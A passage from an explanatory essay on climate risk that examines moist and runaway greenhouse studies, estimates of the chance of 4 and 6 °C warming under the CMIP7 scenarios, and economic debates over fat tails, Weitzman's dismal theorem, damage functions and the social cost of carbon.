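The two studies that found a runaway in three-dimensional models did not raise CO2 above its recent level. Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016) did so in *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing*, and found that raising CO2 destabilised the climate as readily as increasing sunlight. They modelled an idealised planet with no sea ice or seasons, covered entirely by an ocean 50 metres deep, which started about 6 °C warmer than the Earth.

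At 770 ppm the planet warmed but remained similar to the Earth. At 1,520 ppm it jumped to a new stable climate with an average surface temperature above 330 K (57 °C). The upper air held more than 0.1% water vapour, the usual mark of a moist greenhouse. On the present Earth, very little vapour gets that high, because a cold layer at the top of the troposphere freezes it out. In a hot climate this layer rises into thinner air, where the same amount of vapour makes up a larger share of the air.

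Clouds caused the jump. As the planet warmed, the circulation weakened and tropical storms spread into the regions where dry air had been sinking. Their high, cold tops trapped heat, so between about 300 and 330 K the planet gained more energy the warmer it became. Above that range the clouds thickened and reflected enough sunlight to restore the balance. The planet did not return to its old climate when CO2 was lowered to 770 ppm, but it did at 354 ppm.

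Popp and colleagues say that the Earth would need more CO2 than their simulated planet did. An earlier version of their model, set up for the Earth, stayed stable at 4,480 ppm and became unstable at 8,960. They estimate that starting 6 °C warmer, as their planet did, has about the same effect as quadrupling CO2, so 1,520 ppm in their simulation would correspond to roughly 6,000 ppm on Earth. That is more than burning all fossil fuel would produce, but not by a wide margin.

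Other models are more stable. Russell, Lacis and colleagues (2013), in *Fast atmosphere‐ocean model runs with large changes in CO2*, raised CO2 to 256 times its 1950 level, about 80,000 ppm, and found no runaway. Warming per doubling of CO2 peaked at 8 °C between 8 and 32 times the 1950 level. Popp and colleagues suspect that this model's simplified clouds made it too stable, and say the CO2 threshold in their own model is probably near the low end. The main disagreement is over the dry subtropics. Leconte and colleagues found that the tropical circulation strengthened and dried them further, while Popp and colleagues found that it weakened and moistened them. According to *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (2025), a full runaway is probably unreachable at or below the present level of sunlight, but the CO2 threshold for a moist greenhouse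 is still in dispute.

In a moist greenhouse, the heat would endanger people, but the ocean would be lost too slowly to matter to them. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that even in a full runaway, where hydrogen escapes much faster, losing an ocean's worth of water takes a few hundred million years.

### A 2025 preprint

Karnaukhov, Lyuksyutov and colleagues (2025) state in the subtitle of *Considerations of Earth' climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* that a runaway is "still possible". They fitted exponential curves to CO2 and temperature, assumed that both grow at the same rate, and combined the result with the IPCC's figures for forcing and ocean heat. They obtained a sensitivity of 2.0 to 7.0 °C and a λ between −1.91 and −0.56 W/m² per °C.

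Karnaukhov and colleagues calculated sensitivity, but not a ceiling on emission, the sunlight that a hotter planet would absorb, or the probability of a runaway, although they write that this probability "increases significantly". Their λ is negative over the whole range, so even at their highest sensitivity, warming is strongly amplified but eventually stops. Their argument for a runaway depends on carbon released from soils, permafrost and the ocean, but they do not estimate how much would be released. Such a release could at most carry the planet towards a hothouse. A runaway would still require absorbed sunlight to exceed the ceiling on emission.

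They also write that warming could very probably pass about 3 °C within twenty years, but their fitted curve reaches only about 2.2 °C in 2045. The preprint gives no reason to change the estimates above.

### The argument from survival

The Earth has been much hotter than it is now and kept its oceans. Goldblatt and colleagues note that CO2 and temperature were both higher in the Eocene than they expect them to be in the foreseeable future, and no runaway greenhouse followed. They infer that human emissions are unlikely to cause one.

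This argument has to account for the Sun, which was about 1% fainter in the early Eocene. That reduced absorbed sunlight by about 2.4 W/m², a little over half the forcing from a doubling of CO2. The IPCC's range of 1,150 to 2,500 ppm for the period therefore corresponds to about 760 to 1,650 ppm under today's Sun. The Eocene provides good evidence about concentrations in that range but little about 5,000 ppm.

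Past temperatures provide a second test of the model used by Popp and colleagues, in which the planet had no stable climate with an average surface temperature between about 25 and 61 °C. Reconstructions put the early Eocene at about 27 °C and the thermal maximum before it at about 34 °C, and the real planet cooled again after both. Either those reconstructions are too warm or the instability starts at a higher temperature on the real Earth. In two other three-dimensional models, sensitivity rises sharply only from about 37 to 42 °C. The geological record cannot be used to test those models because the hottest global average in the past 485 million years was just below that range.

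An even larger amount of CO2 may have ended the "snowball" episodes more than 600 million years ago, when the atmosphere probably had to reach about 10% CO2 to melt the ice. But the Sun was 6% fainter then, and Goldblatt and colleagues calculate that a steam atmosphere would have absorbed 12 W/m² less sunlight than it would today. That equals the excess of absorbed sunlight over emitted heat in their table of fluxes, so a runaway was hardly possible then. They suggest that if the Earth froze over again, the thaw might cause a runaway.

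A more general objection is that a runaway would have sterilised the planet, so nobody could be here to study a record that contained one. If each of ten hot periods had a 50% chance of ending in a runaway, about one planet in a thousand would survive all ten. Any geologists would live on one of the survivors and find an unbroken record of stability, just as they would if the chance had been zero. Goldblatt and colleagues acknowledge this observer bias, and add that we cannot infer the size of any safety margin from past climates.

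The objection is strongest if the same conditions could have led to either outcome. But physics mostly determines whether a given mixture of gases and sunlight allows a stable climate, so the same conditions give the same result. If 1,500 ppm under today's Sun left no stable climate, equivalent conditions in the Eocene would have left none either, and the Earth would not have recovered. Selection cannot explain that away, because the evidence for Eocene heat comes from shells and fossil molecules and does not depend on the planet's survival.

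Chance matters more near a threshold, where a natural swing in temperature could decide whether a runaway begins. If Earth had often come that close, there would probably be traces of it, since small changes in CO2 would have caused enormous changes in temperature. Estimates of climate sensitivity during past hot periods are mostly between 3 and 8 °C per doubling of CO2, which is high but far from unlimited. This evidence is not conclusive because, as Goldblatt and Watson point out, a climate might jump to a hotter state without approaching it gradually.

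Simulated planets avoid the bias because researchers can count the ones that become uninhabitable. *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* simulates planets over billions of years and checks each for uninhabitable heat and for a deep freeze. In one 4-billion-year example run, high CO2 and temperature sped up rock weathering enough to prevent a massive build-up of CO2. Weathering protects a planet from slow changes, but it takes at least ten thousand years to remove a sudden pulse of carbon.

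## How probable extreme warming is once emissions are counted

The planet could warm by 4 or 6 °C even if a true runaway is out of reach. How likely that is depends on how much people emit, how much of it stays in the air, and how strongly the planet responds. On the newest evidence, the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5 °C is somewhere between 2 and 5%. That is therefore not the chance of reaching any particular temperature, since a very sensitive planet with low emissions may warm less than a moderately sensitive one with high emissions.

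### From a concentration to a temperature

The eventual warming is the sensitivity S multiplied by the number of doublings of CO2 since pre-industrial times, when the concentration was about 280 ppm. A concentration of 700 ppm is 2.5 times that level, and

log₂(700/280) = 1.32 doublings

At 700 ppm, the planet would eventually warm by 3.7 °C if S is 2.8 °C and by 5.9 °C if S is 4.5 °C. The sensitivity needed for warming to exceed 6 °C is 6 °C at 560 ppm, slightly more than 4.5 °C at 700 ppm, and 4 °C at 800 ppm.

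This calculation leaves out several things, starting with pollutants other than CO2. In 2025 all the human influences that warm the planet added up to about 4.1 W/m², or roughly 570 ppm of CO2-equivalent. Cooling from aerosols brought the net figure down to about 480 ppm, compared with about 430 ppm of actual CO2. If countries clean up their air without cutting greenhouse gases, the net figure will rise towards 570 ppm.

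The ocean also delays the warming. With a sensitivity of 2.8 °C, the present net forcing would cause about 2.2 °C of warming if it lasted for centuries, but the planet has warmed by only about 1.4 °C so far. TCR is therefore a better guide than S to the temperature when CO2 first reaches 700 ppm. A TCR of 1.8 °C per doubling, multiplied by 1.32 doublings, gives 2.4 °C of warming. The actual warming would be somewhat higher, because CO2 is rising more slowly than the 1% a year assumed in the definition of TCR, which gives the ocean more time to warm.

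The remaining 1.3 °C would follow only if CO2 stayed at 700 ppm. According to *Good news on climate change*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that would take centuries of small and very precise emissions to replace what the ocean absorbs. If emissions stopped, CO2 would fall. Wagner and Weitzman (2015) give a rule of thumb in the notes to *Climate Shock* that about 70% of the rise above 280 ppm remains after a century without emissions and about 40% after a thousand years. By this rule, a peak of 700 ppm would decline to about 570 ppm after a century and 450 ppm after a thousand years. Even with S = 4.5 °C, the level after a century would support only 4.7 °C of warming.

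Extreme warming is more likely if feedbacks strengthen as the planet warms. With the average strengthening found in climate models, the sensitivity needed to reach 6 °C at 700 ppm falls from about 4.5 °C to between 4.1 and 4.4 °C, depending on how much of the effect the estimate of S already includes.

### Wagner and Weitzman's 11%

Writers on catastrophic risk still quote about a one-in-ten chance that warming will exceed 6 °C. The figure comes from the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who multiplied a concentration by a range of sensitivities, as shown above.

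Wagner and Weitzman started from the IPCC's 2013 assessment, which gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. They put the probability of that range at 78%, midway between the IPCC's thresholds for "likely" (66%) and "very likely" (90%), which left 11% on each side. They fitted a log-normal curve, which is skewed towards high values, and got a median of 2.6 °C and a 3.1% chance of a sensitivity above 6 °C. They then combined the curve with 700 ppm of CO2-equivalent, a level based on the International Energy Agency's projection of where policies at the time would lead. This gave a 10.6% chance that warming would eventually exceed 6 °C. Other readings of the IPCC's ranges gave 14 to 15%.

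The next table shows the same calculation for the 2020 sensitivity estimate by Sherwood and colleagues and the 2026 update by Cooper and colleagues. These two columns are based on the assumption that λ is roughly normally distributed in the upper tail.

| Final level (ppm CO2-equivalent) | Sensitivity needed for 6 °C | Chance of more than 6 °C, 2015 estimate | With 2020 sensitivity | With 2026 sensitivity |
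|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 6.2 °C | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 600 | 5.5 °C | 4.9% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 700 | 4.5 °C | 10.6% | 6% | 2% |
| 800 | 4.0 °C | 17.3% | 15% | 5% |

Most of the decline comes from better evidence on sensitivity, which lowers the estimated chance of extreme warming at 700 ppm from 10.6% to about 2%. The rest comes from lower emissions, because current policies are now projected to lead to a little over 600 ppm in 2100. With Wagner and Weitzman's own curve, the lower concentration alone would only have halved the chance.

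The decline is less certain than it appears in the last column, because it depends on corrections for ice-age and Pliocene warming patterns. If those corrections are wrong, the 2020 column is the better guide. The 2020 estimate is also not very reassuring at 800 ppm, because its median sensitivity is half a degree higher than the one Wagner and Weitzman used.

*Good news on climate change* puts the chance of more than 6 °C of warming under current policy at well below 1%, and attributes the fall from 11% to lower emissions and a lower probability of very high climate sensitivity. Both explanations are correct, but part of the apparent fall comes from a shorter time horizon. The 11% is for eventual warming if greenhouse gas concentrations never fall, while the newer figure is for warming by 2100 and assumes that emissions stop then.

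### The CMIP7 scenarios

Climate modellers represent future emissions with a small set of scenarios. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven designed for the newest round of model comparisons. Carbon Brief ran these and the older scenarios through FaIR, a simple climate model, using 841 versions of the model that match the IPCC's range for sensitivity, the observed warming and the heat in the ocean. The table shows the previous highest-emissions scenario and five of the new ones.

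| Scenario | CO2 emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, the previous highest | 7,600 | 4.6 °C (3.5–6.2) |
| High: governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium: policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-low: stronger cuts begin in 2040 | 1,757 | 2.3 °C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low: warming likely stays below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.7) |
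| Very low: 1.5 °C with little overshoot | 310 | 1.6 °C (1.1–2.5) |

A rough check supports the High figure. The scenario's 3,820 billion tonnes of CO2 contain about 1,040 billion tonnes of carbon. At the IPCC's central ratio of warming to carbon emitted, that adds 1.7 °C to the present 1.4 °C, for a total of 3.1 °C. Other gases and cleaner air account for the small remainder.

The highest scenario now leads to 3.3 °C in 2100, far below the 4.6 to 4.9 °C in the three previous rounds. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become so cheap that even a government hostile to climate policy would be unlikely to build the coal plants that SSP5-8.5 required. World coal use has also levelled off. Van Vuuren and colleagues now call emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible.

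But only part of the fall in projected warming reflects progress. The old top scenarios were worst-case estimates for worlds without any climate policy, though many readers took them for forecasts. Projected warming is about 1.7 °C higher under SSP5-8.5 than under current policies. Carbon Brief estimates that real emissions cuts explain about 0.7 °C of this difference, and that the rest of the warming was never likely.

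The new set includes a reversal of policy in its High scenario, where nationalism and trade barriers end cooperation on climate and countries turn back to their own fossil fuels. They burn more than the known reserves that companies can extract profitably today, but less than the estimated total in the ground. The Medium scenario excludes both reversals and improvements, so the "current policy" projections that news reports quote describe a policy freeze that probably won't happen.

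Van Vuuren and colleagues deliberately assign no probabilities to their scenarios, but they expect the High and Very low scenarios to be less likely than those in between, because they asked modellers to push each of these two as far as was plausible. They also deliberately leave out the damage that warming does to societies. A country that lost harvests and infrastructure might grow more slowly and emit less, or it might abandon costly plans to cut emissions. They judge the High scenario plausible only on the assumption that no such damage occurs, and the omission matters most in that scenario because the damage would be greatest.

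Earlier CMIP rounds gave every model the same CO2 concentrations, which hid the uncertainty about how much carbon land and ocean absorb. Most CMIP7 runs improve on this by starting from emissions and having each model calculate the concentration. Methane levels are still fixed in advance, so extra methane from warming wetlands or thawing ground cannot add to the simulated warming.

### The chance of 4 and 6 °C by 2100

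Estimates of warming under present policies are close together. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.7 °C in 2100, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. A September 2026 report from the UN Environment Programme gives 2.6 °C, according to Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’* (2026). Carbon Brief's figure of 2.9 °C for the Medium scenario is the highest of the three.

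Cooper and colleagues calculated what their narrower range of sensitivity implies for SSP2-4.5, an older middle scenario with emissions roughly like those of Medium. They took a large set of FaIR runs with different sensitivities, all consistent with measured warming up to 2022, and resampled them to match their new distribution of sensitivity. The median warming for 2081–2100 was 2.5 °C, with a 90% range of 1.9 to 3.2 °C. Without the corrections for past warming patterns, the median was 2.7 °C and the range 2.1 to 3.5 °C. The corrections lowered the upper limit of warming by only 0.3 °C, far less than they lowered the upper limit of sensitivity, whose full effect takes centuries to appear.

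Carbon Brief published the chances of warming exceeding 4 °C for its FaIR runs. The table adds estimates for 6 °C, and for the High scenario in 2100, which come from fitting skewed curves to the published percentiles.

| | Medium, above 4 °C | Medium, above 6 °C | High, above 4 °C | High, above 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 3% | under 0.1% | about 15% | under 0.1% |
| By 2150 | 25% | under 1% | 60% | about 4% |
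| Long term, if emissions continue | 50% | 5–10% | 95% | about 50% |

The same method gives SSP5-8.5 a 7% chance of exceeding 6 °C by 2100. Lower emissions make that outcome negligible this century in either new scenario, even with the IPCC's older, wider range for sensitivity. The entries under 0.1% mean only that no version of the model produces such warming. A few hundred versions are too few to measure a probability that small, and the chance that the model itself is badly wrong is surely larger.

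The 4 °C figures for 2100 are less settled because they depend on TCR. With the sensitivity range from Cooper and colleagues, the chance of exceeding 4 °C under Medium falls from 3% to below 1%. Boardman and colleagues also find that projections for this century belong in the low to middle part of the CMIP6 model range. But the higher TCR that Gyuleva and colleagues infer from satellite trends would make the remaining warming about a quarter larger. Warming under Medium would then reach about 3.3 °C in 2100, with roughly a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 4 °C.

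Carbon that the models omit matters less on this timescale. At 3 °C of warming, permafrost carbon would add roughly 0.1 °C by 2100 on the central estimate, and about 0.2 °C at the top of the range.

### The chance over several centuries

Most of the risk of extreme warming comes after 2100. Emissions in the High scenario are still 55 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2100, about a third more than today's. Van Vuuren and colleagues extend each scenario to 2500 with simple rules. In High, emissions stay slightly above their 2100 level until 2180 and then fall to zero over the next century. In Medium, they fall to zero by 2250. Warming settles at around 6 °C in High and 4 °C in Medium.

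On that path, emissions under High total roughly 7,000 billion tonnes of CO2 after 2100, nearly twice the total between now and 2100. If between a third and two thirds of all the carbon emitted stayed in the air, CO2 would reach about 900 to 1,400 ppm. Stratocumulus decks might begin to break up within that range. FaIR does not simulate this breakup, so the 6 °C does not include any warming it would cause.

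A lower chance of high sensitivity reduces the risk of extreme warming more over centuries than by 2100, because long-term warming in the table above is roughly proportional to sensitivity. With the sensitivity range from Cooper and colleagues, the long-term chance of exceeding 6 °C falls to about 2% in Medium and 35% in High. However, they assume that the ice sheets stay largely intact this century. That assumption is less safe over several centuries, and losing the West Antarctic ice sheet could raise these percentages.

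Calculating an overall probability from the table requires a probability for each emissions path. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has a 5% chance of following High to the end, a 25% chance of following Medium to the end, and a 70% chance of emitting less. The chance of exceeding 4 °C by 2100 is then about 2%, and the chance of eventually exceeding 6 °C is about 2 to 4%, depending on the range of sensitivity used. Raising the weight on High to 15% at the expense of the lower paths increases the chance of eventually exceeding 6 °C to about 6 to 9%.

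That shift in emissions changes the result more than the choice between the two sensitivity ranges does. It is also harder to support with evidence, because it depends on what people will burn in the 2100s. Following the High scenario to the end would require emissions to stay above today's level for about 80 years after 2100, with clean energy already cheap. A weight of 15% therefore looks too high, but no data exist from which to derive a better one.

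## Why improbable outcomes can dominate a risk assessment

Under the illustrative weights in the previous section, the chance of eventually exceeding 6 °C is 2 to 4%. How much a chance that small should matter depends on how bad the outcome would be. The standard method in economics is to give each outcome a welfare score, called utility, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and add up the results.

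Losing a given sum hurts a poor society more than a rich one, so weighting outcomes by money lost gives different results from weighting them by utility lost. A common formula for utility is −1/c, where c is consumption as a share of its present level. Halving consumption lowers utility from −1 to −2, and halving it again lowers it to −4. The table applies this formula to an invented example.

| Chance | Consumption lost | Chance × money loss | Utility lost | Chance × utility lost |
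|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 2.70% | 1/0.97 − 1 = 0.031 | 0.028 |
| 9% | 15% | 1.35% | 1/0.85 − 1 = 0.176 | 0.016 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.90% | 1/0.10 − 1 = 9 | 0.090 |
| Total | | 4.95% | | 0.134 |

The catastrophe accounts for 18% of the expected money loss (0.90/4.95) but about two thirds of the expected welfare loss (0.090/0.134). A society with this utility function would give up 12% of its consumption for certain to avoid the gamble, more than twice the expected money loss.

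The answer is very sensitive to the worst case. If the outcome with a 1% chance were a loss of 99% instead of 90%, the expected monetary loss would hardly change, but the society would give up 51% of its consumption to avoid the risk. At a loss of 99.9%, it would give up 91%. Nobody can say which of these losses a climate catastrophe would cause.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman showed how severe this problem can become in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). In his two-period model, consumption is 1 today and C about two centuries from now, after climate damage. He asks how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future.

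The weight of an improbable outcome in a risk assessment depends on marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption. If C is consumption as a fraction of today's level, marginal utility is C^−η, where η measures risk aversion. Utility of −1/C corresponds to η = 2, so an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is today at C = 0.1 and 10,000 times as much at C = 0.01.

1. The logarithm of future consumption is ln C = μ + sZ. Z is a random shock of known shape, and s sets how widely the outcomes spread. Weitzman treats s as a loose stand-in for climate sensitivity, because it magnifies whatever shock arrives.
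2. Nobody knows s. The analyst starts with a prior proportional to 1/s^m, which makes large values unlikely without ruling any of them out, and updates it with n observations.
3. The remaining doubt about s fattens the tail. If Z is normal and s is known, an outcome five standard deviations below the mean has a probability of 1 in 3.5 million. If the analyst has to estimate s from ten observations, it is about 1 in 3,700. Far out in the tail, the probability density of y = ln C shrinks only as 1/|y|^(n+m).
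4. Marginal utility meanwhile grows as e^(η|y|). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product of the two increases without limit and expected marginal utility is infinite.

More data would increase n, but no finite n changes the conclusion. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Read literally, it implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to make the future slightly safer. It rests on these assumptions:

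- society maximises expected utility, and its risk aversion stays above zero however poor it becomes;
- consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero;
- the unknown s multiplies shocks to the *logarithm* of consumption, and the prior on s declines only as a power of s;
- the data are finite.

Weitzman also used rough numbers to argue that the tail matters in practice. The 95th percentiles of 22 published estimates of sensitivity averaged 7 °C. Adding 0.067 to the feedback factor f to account for carbon release raised this to 11.5 °C, which Weitzman rounded down to a 5% chance of more than 10 °C from doubled CO2. William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, objected that it is a mistake to average the percentiles of separate studies, because combining partly independent studies narrows the range. Later evidence favours Nordhaus on the size of the tail. The 2026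 update puts the 95th percentile at 4.0 °C, and the same carbon adjustment raises it to just over 5 °C.

### How fat the tail has to be

A fat tail alone does not make expected marginal utility infinite. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010 draft, published 2011) uses a simpler model in which the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k. Multiplying this by marginal utility, c^(−η), gives c^(k−η), whose integral near zero is finite if η is less than k + 1. With η = 2, the integral is infinite only if k is 1 or less. Weitzman's tail is much fatter because its power law applies to the logarithm of consumption.

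Nordhaus estimated the tail from economic history, using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the decade-long periods, and by more than half in about 1%. The estimated tail exponent was 4.2 for all these disasters and about 2.3 for the very worst. Taking 3 as typical, Nordhaus concluded that the dismal theorem would hold only if η, which measures risk aversion, were at least 4, higher than economists normally observe.

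That conclusion is too reassuring. The exponents describe the chance of falling *below* a given level of consumption, so they correspond to k + 1, not k. Exponents of 3 and 2.3 therefore require an η of only 3 and 2.3, respectively. Both are within the usual range of 1.5 to 4 given in Pindyck (2010), *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. The ruined countries in the sample could also trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would not be possible in a global collapse.

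Another objection is that the total value of saving can be finite even if the first unit saved is infinitely valuable. Suppose future consumption has a 1% chance of being zero and a 99% chance of equalling today's. With η = 2 and no discounting, the first unit saved is infinitely valuable. But if people can store consumption safely, the best amount to store is only about 13% of today's, because each further unit is worth much less.

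Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that climate policy cannot store consumption safely. Cutting emissions only changes the odds. Suppose that the probability density of warming T falls as T^−g and that consumption falls as T^−d at high temperatures. Expected welfare is then finite only if

g > 1 + d(η − 1)

In Roe and Baker's curve for climate sensitivity, the probability density at high values falls with the square of sensitivity (g = 2). In Nordhaus's economic model, DICE, consumption at high temperatures falls with the square of warming (d = 2). With these values, expected welfare losses become infinite once η, which measures risk aversion, reaches 1.5. With d = 6.7, a value that Millner takes from Weitzman's later work, they become infinite at 1.15.

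However, g = 2 describes warming at equilibrium, which a very sensitive planet takes extremely long to reach. The delay grows roughly with the square of the sensitivity. In a simple model that Millner discusses, warming at any given date therefore has an upper limit, even if sensitivity has none. Millner answers that consumption must reach zero at *some* temperature, well before the average reaches the boiling point of blood, and that any chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite if η is 1 or more. That is correct, but the infinity then comes from the assumptions about damage and utility, not from the climate evidence.

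The statistical assumptions are also open to doubt. Millner sees no good reason why climate sensitivity should scale the logarithm of consumption, and notes that another standard rule for expressing ignorance gives an exponential prior on s, which has a much thinner tail. Changing the prior would not by itself make expected marginal utility finite. If Z is normal, expected marginal utility for a given s grows as exp(η²s²/2), faster than the exponential prior declines.

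### Limits on how bad a catastrophe can be

The most persuasive criticism is that, with η above 1, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus points out that a society with this utility function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10⁻²⁰, which no real society would do.

Weitzman had already set a floor on consumption, based on the value of a statistical life. This value is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, roughly 100 times annual consumption per person. If a statistical life is worth V years of consumption and η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + V) of present consumption, or about 1% for V = 100. The most that people would pay to remove a chance p of catastrophe is then a share pV/(1 + pV) of one year's consumption. The end of civilisation might deserve a larger V than one person's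 death, but nobody knows how much larger.

| Chance of catastrophe | Payment if V = 100 | Payment if V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% |

The 83% figure Weitzman quotes sounds more extreme than it is because it covers a single year. The same sacrifice of welfare, spread over 50 years without discounting, would be about 9% a year.

Pindyck capped marginal utility instead and found that a thin tail can then justify more action than a fat one. The comparison was between two distributions for warming by 2100, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. The chance of exceeding 10 °C was 0.7% with the thin (exponential) tail and 4% with the fat (Pareto) tail. Marginal utility stopped rising at a chosen temperature, and Pindyck's formulas give these expected values:

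| Marginal utility stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 15 °C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| No limit | 13 | Infinite |

The thin tail comes out ahead in the first row because it gives more probability to 2 or 3 °C of warming, where Pindyck's damage formula, c = 1/(1 + T), already produces very large losses. The formula implies a 58% loss of consumption at today's 1.4 °C. With more plausible damage at low temperatures, most of the harm would come from temperatures that the fat tail makes more likely. Pindyck's example proves that a tail's fatness alone cannot decide policy, but it is weak evidence that thin tails are the greater worry for the climate.

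Millner prefers a smooth utility function in which marginal utility stays finite at zero consumption. This works as if everyone had a small reserve that no catastrophe could take away. In one example with a very fat tail, raising this reserve from 0.001 to 1 lowered the value of guaranteed future consumption by a factor of about 10⁸. Millner also cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky that, when utility has a lower limit, events that are improbable enough cannot change the ranking of two policies. How improbable they must be depends on where the limit lies, and a 1% chance may be far too large to ignore.

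Even if each person's utility has a limit, the total for society may not. In Millner's example, people differ in risk aversion, and a tiny, extremely averse minority makes the total infinite at a consumption level above zero. The example requires risk aversion with no upper limit, which is impossible in a finite population, but a few very cautious people could still sway the result.

Another problem is that Weitzman's model in effect measures the average welfare of whoever is alive, yet a collapse in consumption would also kill people. Millner suggests adding up the difference between each living person's welfare and a fixed level, a rule called critical-level utilitarianism. If the population fell from 8 billion to 80 million, the survivors' misery would then count a hundredth as much as the same misery among 8 billion, whereas average welfare would be the same in both cases. The rule reduces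 the effect of catastrophes on the total, though the lives lost still count as a loss.

### What is left without the infinity

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman uses the infinity to express formally that the answer depends on how an analyst treats the extremes. He never claimed that society should spend everything on the climate. A floor on consumption or a cap on temperature removes the infinity, but the resulting number may still be very large, and it changes with the floor or cap chosen.

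This weaker claim survives the criticism, and Nordhaus accepts part of it. In one of his examples, planners decide how far from a geological fault people may build, first considering only earthquakes likely to strike within 100 years, then 1,000, then 10,000. The extreme tail hardly matters if the safe distance levels off at about 100 metres, but it determines the decision if the distance keeps growing, from 200 to 400 to 1,000 metres. Climate economists can run the same test by including ever worse outcomes and checking whether the recommended policy stops changing. Nordhaus expected that it would. The published article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), finds no universal rule for when cost–benefit analysis applies.

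Simulations can miss improbable outcomes without anyone noticing. Economists often run a model many times with randomly chosen inputs and average the results. In 1,000 runs, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing. Weitzman therefore recommended oversampling the worst cases and then correcting for their low probability.

Discounting also matters once the expected loss is finite. A welfare loss 200 years away counts for 14% of its full size at a discount rate of 1% a year, and for 2% at a rate of 2%. Discounting makes no difference in the theorem, because any fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite. In a practical estimate, the discount rate can matter as much as the probability of catastrophe.

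### Economic damage at high warming

A damage function converts warming into lost consumption. DICE and most models like it divide consumption by 1 + D(T), where D grows with the square of the warming. Nordhaus defended the quadratic form in The Week's *The deadly hidden risks within the most prominent economic model*, saying it "fits better than linear or higher order to the available estimates". But Nordhaus wrote in 2010 that those estimates generally stop at about 2.5 °C, so the good fit is almost no evidence about damage at 6 °C.

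The next table compares three damage functions that agree at low warming. The standard one uses D = 0.0028T², which matches the 6.5% loss at 5 °C that Millner reports for DICE. Weitzman's alternative multiplies consumption by exp(−0.0028T²). The steep one adds (T/6)^6.7 to the standard D. Millner attributes the exponent to Weitzman, and the 6 is an assumption that puts the loss at 6 °C near one half.

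| Warming | Standard | Exponential | Steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 °C | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 °C | 4.3% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 6 °C | 9% | 10% | 52% |
| 10 °C | 22% | 24% | 97% |

No existing data can show whether the standard or the steep damage function is right above about 3 °C. Suppose there is a 97% chance of 3 °C of warming and a 3% chance of 6 °C, and utility is −1/c, where c is consumption. The 6 °C case then accounts for 11% of the expected welfare loss under the standard function and 49% under the steep one. Even if its probability is only 1%, it still accounts for 24% under the steep function. At present, uncertainty about damage therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about climate sensitivity.

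Risk estimates also depend on how a model combines warming damage with economic growth. DICE multiplies consumption by a loss factor, so a future much richer than today remains much richer after the loss. Weitzman considered subtracting the harm from utility instead, which suits losses that money cannot easily replace, such as lives or ecosystems. With that change alone, DICE's optimal emission cuts become considerably faster, even with no uncertainty about the climate.

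### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the total future harm, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of CO2. Governments use it to judge how much a cut in emissions is worth. It depends on how steeply damage rises with warming at the temperature the world reaches, so the small chance of extreme warming can affect the social cost of carbon more than it affects the total loss.

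If, in the same two cases, the planet reaches 6 °C because it is twice as sensitive, each tonne causes twice as much warming. With the standard function, each extra degree also does twice as much harm at 6 °C as at 3 °C, so a tonne does four times the harm. With the steep function, each extra degree does 30 times as much harm, so a tonne does 60 times the harm. The 3% chance of 6 °C therefore raises the expected cost of a tonne by 9% with the standard function and multiplies it by 2.8 with the steep one.

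In the best-known estimate, tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by about 25%, much less than the difference between the two damage functions above. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), by Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner, reached this figure by combining earlier economic studies of eight tipping points. It also found roughly a 10% chance that together they would more than double the social cost of carbon. Seabed methane and permafrost had the largest effects. The methane share may be too high, because a large release would probably take centuries or longer, but the estimate also omits some tipping points and many of the interactions between them. The 25% increase fits the modest warming that most tipping points would add.

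### The actuaries' reports

*Planetary Solvency*, a 2025 report by Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and scientists at the University of Exeter, warned that global output could fall by half between 2070 and 2090 without prompt action. That figure is a judgement about how severe the damage could become. It has no calculated probability, so it cannot go straight into a sum like the ones above.

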